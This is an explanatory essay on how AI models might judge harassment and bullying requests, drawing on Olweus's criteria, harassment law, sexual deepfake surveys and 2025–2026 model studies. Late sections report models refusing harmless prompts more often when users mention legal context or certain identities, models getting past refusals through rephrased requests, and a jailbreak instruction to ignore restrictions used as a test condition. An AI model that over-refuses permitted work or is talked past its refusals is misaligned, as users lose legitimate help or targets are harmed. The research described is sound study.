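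These shares would be different in a school. People on Twitter often shout at politicians and celebrities, and the target was more powerful in 34 percent of the tweets, eleven times as often as the author was. In a class of thirty, the bully is usually someone the victim has to face every day. The filter for aggressive language also raised most of the shares. In a separate sample of 222 tweets that Ziems and colleagues had not filtered for aggression, about two involved repetition and three involved harmful intent.

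The instruction to choose "equal" without strong evidence of an imbalance would be a problem in any setting, though, because it means counting unknown relationships as equal. An assistant that refused only when all three features were present, and treated unknowns the same way, would allow most requests because it knew nothing about the people involved.

Ziems and colleagues also asked the labellers whether they intuitively considered each tweet cyberbullying. Their answers correlated strongly with harmful intent (0.68), weakly with repetition (0.27) and not at all with the author being more powerful (−0.02).

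It is unclear how many tweets the researchers judged to be cyberbullying, because the paper gives two figures, 0.7 percent and 10.5 percent. The second seems to be a share of the aggressive tweets only, since the paper also reports harmful intent in two ways, as 16.1 percent of all tweets and 21.5 percent of the aggressive ones. But 10.5 percent of the aggressive tweets would be about 7.9 percent of all tweets, which is still eleven times 0.7 percent.

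The larger figure, 7.9 percent, is more plausible because two yes-or-no labels can't correlate strongly if one is far rarer than the other. If 0.7 percent of tweets were cyberbullying and 16.1 percent were harmful, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.19. At 7.9 percent, it would be about 0.67, almost exactly what the paper reports. This comparison assumes that Ziems and colleagues calculated the correlation from the same majority labels, which they don't specify. If 0.7 percent is a mistake, it appears both in a table and in their discussion of the study's limits.

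### Why other datasets dropped a feature

Most researchers who build datasets of labelled messages have not tried to measure all three features. Ziems and colleagues compared eight earlier datasets and found only one whose definition included repetition, harmful intent and power imbalance. Six left out power imbalance.

Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) collected English and Dutch posts from ASKfm, a site where users, many of them teenagers, send each other questions. In *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*, they explain why they left out both power and repetition. Online, they argue, power may come from technical skill, from anonymity, or from the fact that the victim can't get away, and none of these is easy to see in a post. Repetition is unclear because a single humiliating post can hurt someone again and again if many people read or share it, even though its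 author acted only once. They also point out that intent is harder to judge without a tone of voice or a facial expression.

"Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text" defines cyberbullying much more simply, as content that an individual publishes online and that is aggressive or hurtful to a victim. This made the labelling more consistent, with a kappa of 0.59 according to Ziems and colleagues, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. The paper's classifier reached an F1 of 64 percent for English and 61 percent for Dutch. But the simpler definition includes cases that Olweus's was mainly meant to exclude, such as an online insult between two equally popular boys after a football match.

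Psychologists have made similar compromises. *Measuring 8 to 12 year old children's self-report of power imbalance*, which developed a questionnaire on power, kept repetition and power but left out intent, partly because intent is not easy to observe. Between them, researchers have dropped each of Olweus's three features because it was hard to measure.

*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), contrasts classic bullying research, which emphasises all three features, with the many computational studies that still treat cyberbullying as offensive or toxic content in a single post. Scores in those computational studies therefore measure only how well a system recognises such posts.

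### Which weaknesses remain with language models

Ziems and colleagues' models were crude by present standards, and language models interpret a thread far better than word counts do. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats their test with a newer model, but together the studies cover most parts of it.

People now agree very well when they judge only whether a message is hostile. In *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), two reviewers sorted 5,080 YouTube comments into harmful and harmless and reached a kappa of 0.83. For *BenCoDiC* (2026), a collection of 50,250 samples of Bengali discussion about political news, groups of three people reached 0.81 on a yes-or-no label. Some detectors also score highly on labels of this kind. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (2025) reports one with an F1 of 92 percent, averaged across categories.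 But Muminovic found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus all struggled with sarcasm and coded insults. Those models are now old, but a newer one may still miss an insult that depends on what a nickname means in one particular class.

Agreement falls again when people have to judge how bad a message is. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five people as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Agreement across all the comments was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure much like kappa. The five raters agreed unanimously on only 4.1 percent of the 9,553 cyberbullying comments that had one most common severity rating. They had written criteria with examples and could see the surrounding comments, so vague instructions are not the main cause of the disagreement.

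A moderation classifier trained on the majority rating learns to be more certain than the raters were. Bisharat and colleagues recommend predicting how the five raters would have split instead, and found that an adjustment to an existing model achieves most of this with little compute. The adjustment preserves the disagreement but doesn't show which raters were right.

Language models have made the most obvious progress on intent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to AI systems. Three models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, read one detailed definition of each category of harm and judged the intent of each conversation. In all three categories examined, the models were unanimous more often than three human annotators were. Some of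 the human errors were simple ones, such as filing a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition provided. This suggests that part of the low agreement on intent comes from careless labelling, which a model can avoid. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and agreement about what a conversation suggests doesn't prove what the user wanted.

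Detecting repetition depends less on the quality of the model than on which text it is given. *SCCD* (2025), a Chinese dataset, addresses this with two stages of labelling. People and a language model first label every comment under a post. Human annotators then read the post with its labelled comments and decide whether the whole session amounts to cyberbullying. This is a sensible way to recover the repetition criterion that Van Hee and colleagues gave up, but it works only after the comments have been posted.

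Power is hard for both people and models to judge. For *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) asked native speakers to describe the relationships between characters in scenes from French and Egyptian films. The annotators had training, a summary of the story so far and the film clip, yet for the French scenes they agreed only moderately on the difference in power between two speakers (0.57). They agreed almost perfectly on a character's gender (0.98). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.32 on power and GPT-5.1 scored 0.34, although GPT-5.1 matched the humans on gender. Giving Gemini the video hardly improved its score. In Egyptian Arabic, the two models scored 0.23 and 0.12 on power. Stronger models released since by the same companies may have narrowed the gap with people.

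When researchers need conversations with a clear power imbalance, they tend to create the imbalance themselves. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared bullying dialogues generated by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 with dialogues role-played by teenagers. In both sets, the researchers had decided beforehand who would be the bully and who the victim. The models reproduced the direction of this imbalance, but not the finer details of how the exchanges developed.

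## Can a single request be harassment if bullying requires repetition?

A single request can be harassment. Olweus required repetition to exclude trivial incidents, and he accepted that a single serious one could be bullying. An assistant that waited for a second act would apply his definition more strictly than he did. It would also fail in the case that now worries many schools, in which a pupil needs to use AI only once to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

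### What the criterion was for

Olweus explained in 1999 that he required repetition in order to exclude "occasional non-serious negative actions" aimed at one student on one occasion and at a different student on another (quoted in Guerin and Hennessy, 2002, *Pupils’ definitions of bullying*). For example, a boy who trips one classmate on Monday and mocks another's haircut on Thursday is misbehaving, but he hasn't singled anyone out.

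The word "non-serious" matters because Olweus allowed, on the same page of his 1993 book as the definition, that "a single instance of more serious harassment" can be bullying under certain circumstances, which he didn't describe. Guerin and Hennessy think he may have had lasting fear in mind, since the researcher Tattum had argued that the stress of bullying comes partly from what the victim expects to happen next.

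Repetition therefore has two uses. In a questionnaire it stands in for seriousness, because a child can count incidents more easily than she can grade them. It also identifies a relationship in which somebody keeps targeting the same victim. An assistant can often judge seriousness directly from the requested content, but it usually can't tell whether such a relationship exists.

Many children don't think behaviour has to be repeated to count as bullying. Guerin and Hennessy interviewed 166 pupils, mostly about 12 years old, in five Irish primary schools. About 43 percent said that behaviour occurring once or twice was bullying, and adding those who said frequency didn't matter brings the total to just over half. Only 28 percent said it had to happen more often. One boy reasoned that someone who gets away with it once "thinks he can do it again". Because the question grouped "once" with "twice",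 we don't know how many pupils would call a single act bullying. Some pupils in *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* (2026) said that even one act online can do significant harm.

How children use the word "bullying" doesn't determine what it should mean. But Anthropic and Google both forbid bullying without defining it, and many people who read their rules will assume that a single act counts as bullying.

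### One post and many viewers

Researchers disagree about what counts as repetition online. According to *Divergent Perceptual Processes on Cyberbullying Between Victims and Aggressors*, some require that the aggressor continuously send threatening or insulting messages. Others, like Van Hee and colleagues, point to the recurring harm from a single post that spreads. The spread can begin privately, when the only recipient of an embarrassing picture forwards it. *Linguistic and Behavioral Mechanisms of Cyberbullying Among Chinese Social Media Users* (2026) describes how reposts, tags and coordinated comments can make one message part of a collective attack.

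The obvious reply is that the audience, not the author, does the repeating. Suppose a girl posts a cruel caption once. If forty people forward it, those are their acts, and one or two of them may have been showing it to a teacher. She would have done exactly the same thing if nobody had forwarded it, so it seems odd for her classmates' behaviour to decide whether she is a bully. It seems more natural to blame her for one cruel act, and perhaps for its foreseeable consequences.

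Olweus's wording supports this reply only in part, because it can cover malicious forwarding but not an audience as such. In the sentence ASCD prints, the victim is repeatedly exposed to negative actions, which can come from several people. If forty classmates each forward the caption to hurt its target, they have exposed her to forty negative actions. Those who only look at it have not done anything Olweus would count as a negative action, however much she minds their looking.

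Who is responsible for the repetition matters less to an assistant than to a school, which has to divide the blame between the girl and the forty. The assistant only has to decide whether to write the caption, and every later copy depends on that decision. It needs to estimate how far the caption is likely to spread, and the user may help by mentioning the class group chat. Wide reach multiplies whatever harm the content would do, but it isn't a reason to refuse by itself, since people also want restaurant reviews and political cartoons to spread.

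### Four patterns that look alike

A developer that judges each request separately will confuse four quite different situations. The table sets out what would be visible in each.

| Pattern | In the request | In the conversation | In memory or account records | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user wants one item | The content, and perhaps a name and a purpose | Anything the user has said about the target | Usually nothing relevant | There is no pattern yet; the target may see the item later |
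| One user wants hundreds of variants | The number, and any instruction to make them look unrelated | Requests for further batches | A burst of similar output | The assistant, before it writes any of them |
| One user makes many requests over weeks | One item | Only the latest requests, if the user keeps starting new chats | The series, if the company keeps it | The assistant if its memory is on; otherwise the company |
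| Many users each make one request about the same person | One item | Nothing about the other users | One request per account | The target, the platform where the posts appear, or a company that searches across accounts |

A request for hundreds of variants is the easiest pattern to recognise. Suppose a man wants 200 messages telling a named librarian to resign, each in a different voice and some with spelling mistakes. He hasn't sent any of them, so there has been no repetition in Olweus's sense, but his request shows that he is planning it. Someone who wants a joke for a birthday card might ask for a dozen to choose from, but 200 messages in different voices are mainly useful for making one person look like many. A company might need many insults to test its moderation classifier, but it wouldn't need a real librarian's name. If the assistant can also send email, it would be carrying out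 the repetition itself and would almost certainly notice.

Repetition is harder to detect when requests are spread over weeks. Some assistants remember information across conversations, but a user can often turn the memory off, open a second account or switch to another company's product. If he runs an open model on his own computer, no company has a record of what he asked. Repeated requests also aren't necessarily harassment. Thirty requests about the same woman may be drafts of one wedding speech, or an employee's attempts to write a formal complaint about her. A company can't tell these from a campaign of abuse without reading them, which users may reasonably dislike.

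An assistant can do little about the last pattern. Imagine that a popular streamer tells his followers to send something nasty to a critic, and 500 of them each ask an assistant for one insult. Each request is for the sort of minor, one-time act that Olweus wanted to leave out, but the critic receives 500 messages. A rule that required repetition by the user wouldn't count any of these requests as harassment. Anthropic's ban on coordinating harassment fits the streamer well, but his followers needn't mention him when they ask. A company could look for a sudden rise in requests about one name, but a politician's terrible speech causes the same rise. The followers may also be using several companies' assistants, so the critic will know about the campaign long before any of the companies do.

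In that situation, an assistant can only judge each insult by its content. It will refuse the vicious ones but write some of the mild ones, which will still add up to harassment.

### Fake nudes of classmates

A sexual deepfake is a picture or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears naked or engaged in a sexual act. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that making one now takes only a few minutes, hardly any skill and an ordinary photograph. Some teenagers use "nudification" apps built for the purpose, while others use general AI models.

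In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used such an app to make explicit images of more than 30 girls, taking their faces from social media. The girls still had to attend classes with the boys. If the boys made one picture of each girl, they acted more than thirty times without repeating the act against anybody, which makes the case hard to judge by the repetition criterion. It doesn't seem unusual for one incident to have many victims. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) reports that SaferNet Brasil, an online safety organisation, documented 17 incidents at Brazilian schools between August 2025 and February 2026. They had at least 222 victims, or about 13 per incident, all girls or women and some of them teachers.

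Several surveys suggest that roughly one young person in twenty has been a target:

- UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives results from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries. At least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year, and in some of the countries this was 1 child in 25.
- Education Week (2025) reports a figure of 1 in 17 from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation.
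- In SaferNet Brasil's survey of 679 people, mostly aged 16 to 21, 5.3 percent said they had been targets. It ran from January to March 2026.
- Common Sense Media surveyed a representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025. About 5 percent had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves, if one converts its figure for those who had seen any such content into a share of the whole sample.

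The surveys agree partly by luck. They cover different ages and periods, and some of the American teenagers had made the pictures of themselves. SaferNet's sample wasn't representative and contained far more boys than girls.

Figures for the people who make the images are even rougher. In the American survey, 8 percent had created AI sexual content, including 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls, but this includes pictures of fictional characters. SaferNet asked 501 boys and 91 girls whether they had made a sexual deepfake, and 62 boys and no girls said they had.

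It is also unclear how fast the problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs a service where under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. According to Children of the Digital Age, it received 420 reports of suspected fakes or altered images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But reports may rise just because more children have heard of the service, and some of the images were edited without AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, found a slight fall in the share of high school students who had heard of such deepfakes of someone at their school, from 15 percent in the 2023–24 school year, according to K-12 Dive, to 12 percent in CDT's 2025 report. CDT surveyed about 1,000 high school students for its recent research, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*,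 so chance could explain some of the difference.

One picture can do a great deal of damage even when it is a poor fake. *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus* (Ciccarelli, 2026) describes what happened to Tarran Frost, an Australian pupil, at 16, when somebody edited her bikini photograph into a "nude" and sent it to the phones of everyone on a school bus. The maker had used a blemish tool, not AI, and had misspelled her name across the picture. Frost assumed that nobody would believe it, but some classmates did. Sexual rumours followed, and prank calls that had begun earlier went on until she finished school. People take the photo for the worst of it, she said, "but that was really the start of it". Most of the repetition in her case came after the picture, and a photo editor would have had no information about the earlier calls.

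Often nobody could reconstruct the repetition afterwards either. Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it was shared. The most common answers were disappearing posts (55 percent) and private group chats (48 percent). A school that had to prove repeated circulation might find no evidence left.

The law generally doesn't require more than one image. US federal law on child pornography includes pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, also makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake of a minor online in order to humiliate, harass or degrade them, or for anyone's sexual gratification. One publication is enough, though the prosecution has to prove one of those purposes. The Act therefore requires something like intent, the second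 feature of Olweus's definition, but not repetition, the first.

In England and Wales, making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, whether or not the maker wanted to hurt anyone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, so a single request can be a crime.

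In SaferNet's survey, 87 percent of teenage girls but only 62 percent of teenage boys were certain that creating a fake sexual image of someone without consent was a crime in Brazil. An assistant that refuses and briefly explains why may be telling some of them something they didn't know.

These images rule out any policy that requires repetition before an assistant refuses. They are less helpful for deciding what a harassment policy should contain, because an assistant has other reasons to refuse to make them. UNICEF classes sexualised deepfakes of children as child sexual abuse material, which a developer can ban without having any view about bullying. Even Children of the Digital Age, which writes for parents and schools, advises Irish schools against treating every such incident solely as bullying.

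Content that is severe but not sexual is a better test. In 2024, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, charged a school's athletic director over a fake recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. A pupil might likewise ask for a fake suicide note in a classmate's name, or a forged screenshot in which she confesses to stealing from a friend. Rules about sexual images don't cover these requests, and each fake would do harm the first time anyone saw it.

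### "Course of conduct" or "severe or pervasive"

British and American lawmakers and judges have had to decide when one act is enough, and they have produced two quite different tests.

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which Parliament passed mainly to deal with stalking, prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. In England and Wales, a course of conduct against one person must include conduct on at least two occasions. Tes' *Bullying*, an article for teachers, cites the Act as an example of law that takes the victim's perspective, but the victim's belief isn't enough to establish harassment. The person responsible must have known that the conduct amounted to harassment, or a reasonable person with the same information would have thought it did. The Act doesn't require an imbalance of power.

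It can also attribute a person's conduct to someone who helped or encouraged it, so the streamer in the table could be responsible for a course of conduct made up of his followers' messages. It covers the Westfield pattern less well. One act against each of several people can be a course of conduct, but only if the aim is to make somebody do something or stop doing it, as when campaigners threaten a laboratory's staff one by one. Boys who make one fake of each girl for fun don't have that aim.

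In *Law Society v Kordowski* (2011), the English High Court considered a website called Solicitors from Hell, which published abusive allegations about lawyers. The court accepted that publishing such material could be harassment when the publisher knew that the victims would come across it more than once. This gives some legal support to those who count the repeated effects of one post as repetition.

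American courts do not always require repetition to find harassment at work. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that sexual harassment violates federal discrimination law if it is "severe or pervasive" enough to create an abusive working environment. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), it told courts to consider all the circumstances, including how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, and whether it was threatening or humiliating rather than merely offensive. Greater severity can thus make up for lower frequency, so a single sexual assault may be enough, while crude remarks usually have to accumulate.

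Neither Britain nor the United States has been consistent. British equality law, which protects workers and others, doesn't require harassment to be repeated. The Department for Education's *Definitions of bullying and harassment* describes it as any unwanted conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile environment. An American pupil who sues a school for ignoring harassment by classmates faces a harder test than an office worker does. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court required conduct that was severe, pervasive *and* objectively offensive, and doubted that a single incident would be enough.

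The "severe or pervasive" test is a much better model for refusals than the British course-of-conduct test. An assistant has some chance of judging severity from the request, so it can refuse the fake suicide note without knowing anything about the history. Under the course-of-conduct test, it would have to assume a second incident that may never happen.

The definition in District 65's *bully safety tip line*, a page from an American school district, fits even better. It covers severe or pervasive conduct that has, or "can be reasonably predicted" to have, certain effects on a student, such as a substantial effect on health or schoolwork. An assistant needs the part about prediction because it always has to decide beforehand. The district also repeats Olweus's point about serious one-time acts and warns staff that waiting for a pattern before they step in may be dangerous.

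But developers shouldn't copy the American threshold along with the structure. Courts set it high because a finding of harassment can cost an employer a great deal of money, and because they don't want to police every rude remark. When an assistant refuses to write a rhyme, the user only has to do without it. The verse about the boy who smells isn't severe by a court's standards, and in September it isn't pervasive either, so an assistant that applied the workplace test literally would write it.

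Severity is also hard to grade, and Bisharat and colleagues' raters disagreed about it. Developers can avoid part of this problem by listing kinds of content that are severe enough to count as harassment without repetition, such as sexual images of real people, threats, encouragement to self-harm and forged evidence of disgraceful conduct. Recognising a threat is easier for an assistant than deciding whether an insult is mild or moderate. The list wouldn't settle how to treat insults, and repetition can still help there.

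Repetition should count against the user only when the content is hostile. A man who asks for a teasing poem about his brother every birthday is doing no harm. The absence of a known history shouldn't count in the user's favour, because the assistant would rarely see the history if there were one. Ziems and colleagues' labellers agreed poorly about repetition, so an assistant would do better to rely on what users reveal outright than to infer a campaign from hints. Users do mention, for example, that the target has blocked them, or ask for something worse than yesterday's message.

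Suppose the assistant gave the older boy the benefit of the doubt in September and wrote a gentle version of his rhyme. In October he returns to the same conversation and asks for another verse, because the whole class now sings the first one when the younger boy walks in. The new verse may be no crueller than the old one, but the assistant should refuse to write it.

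## Can an assistant tell whether the user means harm?

An assistant can tell that a user means harm when he says so, or when he gives details that would have little use otherwise. Without such evidence it usually can't, because a boy may ask for the same rhyme whether he wants to hurt a classmate or amuse him. Intent is still easier to judge than repetition or power, and Ziems and colleagues' labellers agreed on it most, though only moderately. But a rule that required clear evidence of intent would be easy to evade, and inferring intent from hostile language would lead the assistant to refuse many people who mean no harm.

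### From intent to goals

Olweus's definition covers only deliberate attempts to cause injury or discomfort, so a child who accidentally knocks another over during a game isn't bullying him. But it is often hard to find out what a child intended. A researcher can ask the victim, who has to guess, or the bully, who has a reason to deny meaning harm. A boy who imitates a classmate's walk may only want the others to laugh, and he may sincerely tell a teacher that he didn't mean to hurt anyone.

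Some researchers have therefore replaced intent with goals. In 2014, the psychologists Anthony Volk, Andrew Dane and Zopito Marini defined bullying as aggressive, goal-directed behaviour that harms another person within an imbalance of power. The four characteristics that Kaufman and colleagues asked Dutch pupils about, including goal-directedness, came from Volk and his colleagues. In later studies, a prominent goal is dominance or status among other pupils. The boy who imitates his classmate's walk has that goal even if he means him no harm, because he becomes more popular at the classmate's expense.

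This change helps in judging requests because people admit to goals more readily than to malice. A user will seldom write that he wants to make a colleague cry, but he may well write that he wants everyone in the team chat to laugh at her. But comedians, newspaper columnists and election candidates also seek status by making other people look foolish. Such a goal is a reason for suspicion only if the content is also likely to do harm, which Volk and colleagues' definition requires too.

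### What a request can reveal

Some users state their intent, like the one in OpenAI's example who says he likes to taunt a schoolmate. Others imply it through details, and many give no evidence of it at all. The target's name is weak evidence of intent to harm, because it shows only that the target is real, and birthday poems include names too. Mentioning one of the target's insecurities is stronger evidence, especially if the user wants the text to dwell on it. A plan to send the text to the target, or to post it where the target's friends will see it, is also stronger evidence. Any one of these details may be innocent, but together they are good evidence that the user means harm.

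Suppose a woman's colleague, Martin, has twice presented her work as his own. She could ask an assistant for a message about him in several ways:

- **Venting:** She wants the angriest email to Martin that the assistant can write, and says she will read it once and delete it.
- **Complaint:** She wants an email to their manager that describes what Martin did and gives the dates of both presentations.
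- **Humiliation:** She wants a funny post about Martin for the team chat, and mentions that he stammers and goes red when anybody notices.

The venting request would produce the most hostile language, but it contains little evidence that the user means to hurt Martin, since she has said that he will never see the email. The assistant has no good reason to refuse. It can't check what she says, and she may change her mind and send the email, so it would be sensible for the draft to express her anger and describe his conduct but leave out threats.

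With the complaint, she hopes their manager will reprimand Martin. That would cause him discomfort, so Olweus's wording, taken literally, would cover it. But the discomfort would follow from what Martin did, and the manager can ask for his side of the story. The dates suggest good faith because the manager can check them. The assistant can't check them, and a false complaint with invented dates would look the same to it.

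Of the three requests, the one for the team chat has the friendliest tone and the strongest evidence of intent to harm. Martin's stammer has nothing to do with the stolen work, but she knows that it embarrasses him and wants to draw attention to it in front of people he sees every day. A system that judged intent by angry words would rank the venting email worst and might miss the team chat request.

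### Two ways of getting it wrong

A user can hide intent by leaving out a sentence. If the assistant refuses to write the post about Martin, the woman learns which details to omit, or she can claim that he asked for a roast. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on conversations that include images, reports that several models refused an unsafe request but gave detailed help when the user rephrased it as questions that looked legitimate on their own. The assistant should therefore keep the earlier request in mind. Once the woman has mentioned the stammer and the team chat, a request for a sketch about an unnamed man who can't get his words out is probably still about Martin.

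An assistant that infers intent from tone will refuse some harmless requests. Friends insult each other affectionately, and a novelist may need to write a convincing bully. The rule would be worst for victims who quote their abusers, although harassment policies are meant to protect them. For example, a woman might paste in forty messages from her former husband and ask for a summary for her solicitor. An assistant that reacted to the vocabulary would refuse to help her because of threats and obscenities that he wrote.

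A refusal might also suggest to the woman with the forty messages that she had done something wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines how models word their refusals. They seldom hedge or apologise, and they typically judge the request negatively and suggest that the user do something else. Some older models mostly gave bare refusals, including GPT-4o, where these made up 92 percent of refusals. A bare refusal wouldn't help the woman, but it wouldn't criticise her for asking.

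### How well do language models infer intent?

The test on HarmBench conversations suggested that language models can judge the intent of a conversation more consistently than human annotators. Other studies from 2026 show that recognising intent doesn't guarantee a suitable response. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 640 prompts based on 160 intents. They tested whether a model could identify the general intent behind a prompt, then examined how it responded to the same prompt. In their paired comparisons, the refusal rate fell by 17.5 percentage points. They concluded that the surface form of a prompt can affect a model's safety behaviour even after the model has identified the intent. A model might therefore recognise that the post is meant to embarrass Martin and write it anyway because the request sounds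 cheerful.

One remedy is to train a moderation classifier to describe the user's intent as well as label the message. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) finds that this improves classification. But a classifier trained only to imitate examples tended to repeat any cover story the user supplied. Training that also rewarded faithful descriptions seems to have reduced this problem. Even an accurate description did not always determine the label. Two versions of the classifier described a request in almost identical words, as asking for instructions on illegal activities, yet one labelled it harmful and the other safe.

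Models' judgments of malice also depend on who is speaking to whom. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five models the same jokes with different speakers and listeners, and had them classify the speaker's intent as malicious (scored 1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). On a set of 400 jokes that didn't refer to anyone's identity, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score was 0.77 higher when an able-bodied person told the jokes to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed, and GPT-4o's was 0.41 higher. Across all the pairs of identities, the average gap was much smaller, between 0.07 and 0.20 depending on the model.

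Kim and colleagues also asked the models to write jokes, using 80 request templates with both benign and malicious purposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a wealthy person's jokes about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than a poor person's jokes about a wealthy person. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points. A speaker's wealth may be evidence of his power, but it is weak evidence of what he intends by a joke. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

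Explaining the reason for a request can backfire. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models that a law office could run on its own computers. It used 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, split equally among five categories, including violence, sex and illegal activity. Each prompt was tested in four versions: with no introduction, with a claim that the user was a defence lawyer, with a claim that the user worked for a national supreme court, and with a "jailbreak" instruction to ignore the usual restrictions.

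In the sexual category, the claim to be a lawyer raised refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, from 4 in 200 to 34. The supreme court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusals from 1 to 15. For Apertus and Gemma 4, the legal introductions produced more refusals than the jailbreak did. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing under any condition. The effect also depended on language. With the supreme court introduction, Apertus's refusals of the 200 prompts about violence rose from 3 to 64 in French, but only from 1 to 2 in German.

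Kucherenko and colleagues then tried 30 real legal documents, and Llama's refusals in English rose from 3 to 16. They suggest that harmless prompts on these subjects are already close to what models have learned to refuse, so mentioning the law is enough to trigger a refusal. A later version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adds that explaining this fully would take a substantial research programme.

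These results are worrying for the woman with the forty messages, since mentioning her solicitor might make a small model less willing to help. The researchers tested only small models, so the results don't show that the leading assistants behave this way. They also didn't test harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether stated context helps a model catch real abuse. But a developer shouldn't assume that an innocent explanation makes its assistant less likely to refuse, and could easily test this by adding truthful explanations to harmless requests and counting the refusals.

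### Would foreseeable harm be a better test?

Since intent is hard to establish, a developer could instead ask whether a reasonable person would expect the content to cause serious harm if someone used it as the user describes. Most people could predict the effect of the post about Martin's stammer. The test would also cover a boy who only wants his class to laugh, because the classmate's distress is predictable whether or not he wants it.

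Australia's adult cyber abuse standard makes the assessment of intent more objective but doesn't replace intent with foreseeability. Under section 7 of the Online Safety Act 2021, an "ordinary reasonable person" must conclude that material was likely "intended to have an effect of causing serious harm" to a particular Australian adult. An ordinary reasonable person in the target's position must also regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive. The regulator, eSafety (2024), explains that it isn't enough for someone to have felt seriously harmed.

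A dispute over a post on X shows how much intent matters. In February 2024, the Canadian activist Chris Elston wrote about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to an advisory panel. Elston called Cook a woman and implied that he belonged in a psychiatric ward. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove the post, and X blocked it in Australia. Elston and X appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which overturned the order in July 2025.

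In *Decision and Reasons for Decision*, the tribunal's deputy president, O'Donovan (2025), found the post offensive but not likely to have been intended to cause Cook serious harm. Elston had never heard of Cook before that day. He tagged the WHO in the post but not Cook, and he didn't appear to be trying to start a pile-on. He also used the same language about transgender people generally. O'Donovan had no doubt that Elston was indifferent to whether the post seriously harmed Cook, but held that indifference was not enough. A foreseeable-harm test could have produced a different result, because someone can be indifferent to harm he ought to have foreseen.

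The Commissioner had argued that the reasonable person should consider little more than the post, the linked article and Elston's profile. O'Donovan rejected that limit and considered all the evidence, including Elston's testimony about his motives. He accepted that the post, read alone, looked like an attempt to wound Cook and might have supported a finding of intent, but the other evidence led him not to make that finding. An assistant has about as little to go on as the Commissioner proposed and can't cross-examine the user, so it will sometimes misjudge intent.

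Lack of context can also make a harmful message look innocent. X's lawyers gave the example "I'll see you in Melbourne tonight, darling", sent by a domestic abuser to a woman hiding from him there. If the abuser asked an assistant to correct the spelling, the assistant would have no reason to refuse. A foreseeable-harm test wouldn't help, because the assistant can't foresee harm that depends on facts it doesn't have.

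O'Donovan gave considerable weight to the fact that Elston hadn't tried to bring the post to Cook's attention. A plan to send a message to its target is good evidence of intent, but the lack of such a plan is weaker evidence of innocence than he suggests. He wrote that Cook had to read the post for it to do any harm, but the Act also covers harm caused indirectly when other people see the material. Martin, for example, could be harmed if his colleagues laughed at him over the material before he knew about it.

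The main objection to a foreseeable-harm test is that it punishes careless speech. A man who tells a friend that her first novel is dull may upset her badly without wanting to, and many honest reviews are at least as painful. O'Donovan warned that without an intent requirement, section 7 would provide a "broadly available censorship tool" based on people's emotional responses. This objection is strong against a rule for removing posts but weaker against a rule for refusing requests, because the man can still write to his friend himself. Even so, an assistant that refused to help with anything hurtful would be useless for much ordinary writing.

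The complaint about Martin shows why foreseeable harm can't be the only test. He could lose his job over it, which would probably distress him more than a joke in the team chat, yet the assistant should help to write it. It makes more sense to ask what purpose the hurtful part serves. Leaving out the stammer wouldn't weaken the complaint, but it would remove the joke from the post. The assistant can often tell the user's goal from the request without knowing how the user feels about Martin.

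An independent review recommended a lower threshold for removing posts in Australia. A post would qualify if it was menacing, harassing or seriously offensive and the poster probably intended it to have some "effect" on a particular adult. Ministers did not adopt the recommendation in the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), but they left it open for further analysis. They thought expanding the scheme would probably be burdensome and counterproductive.

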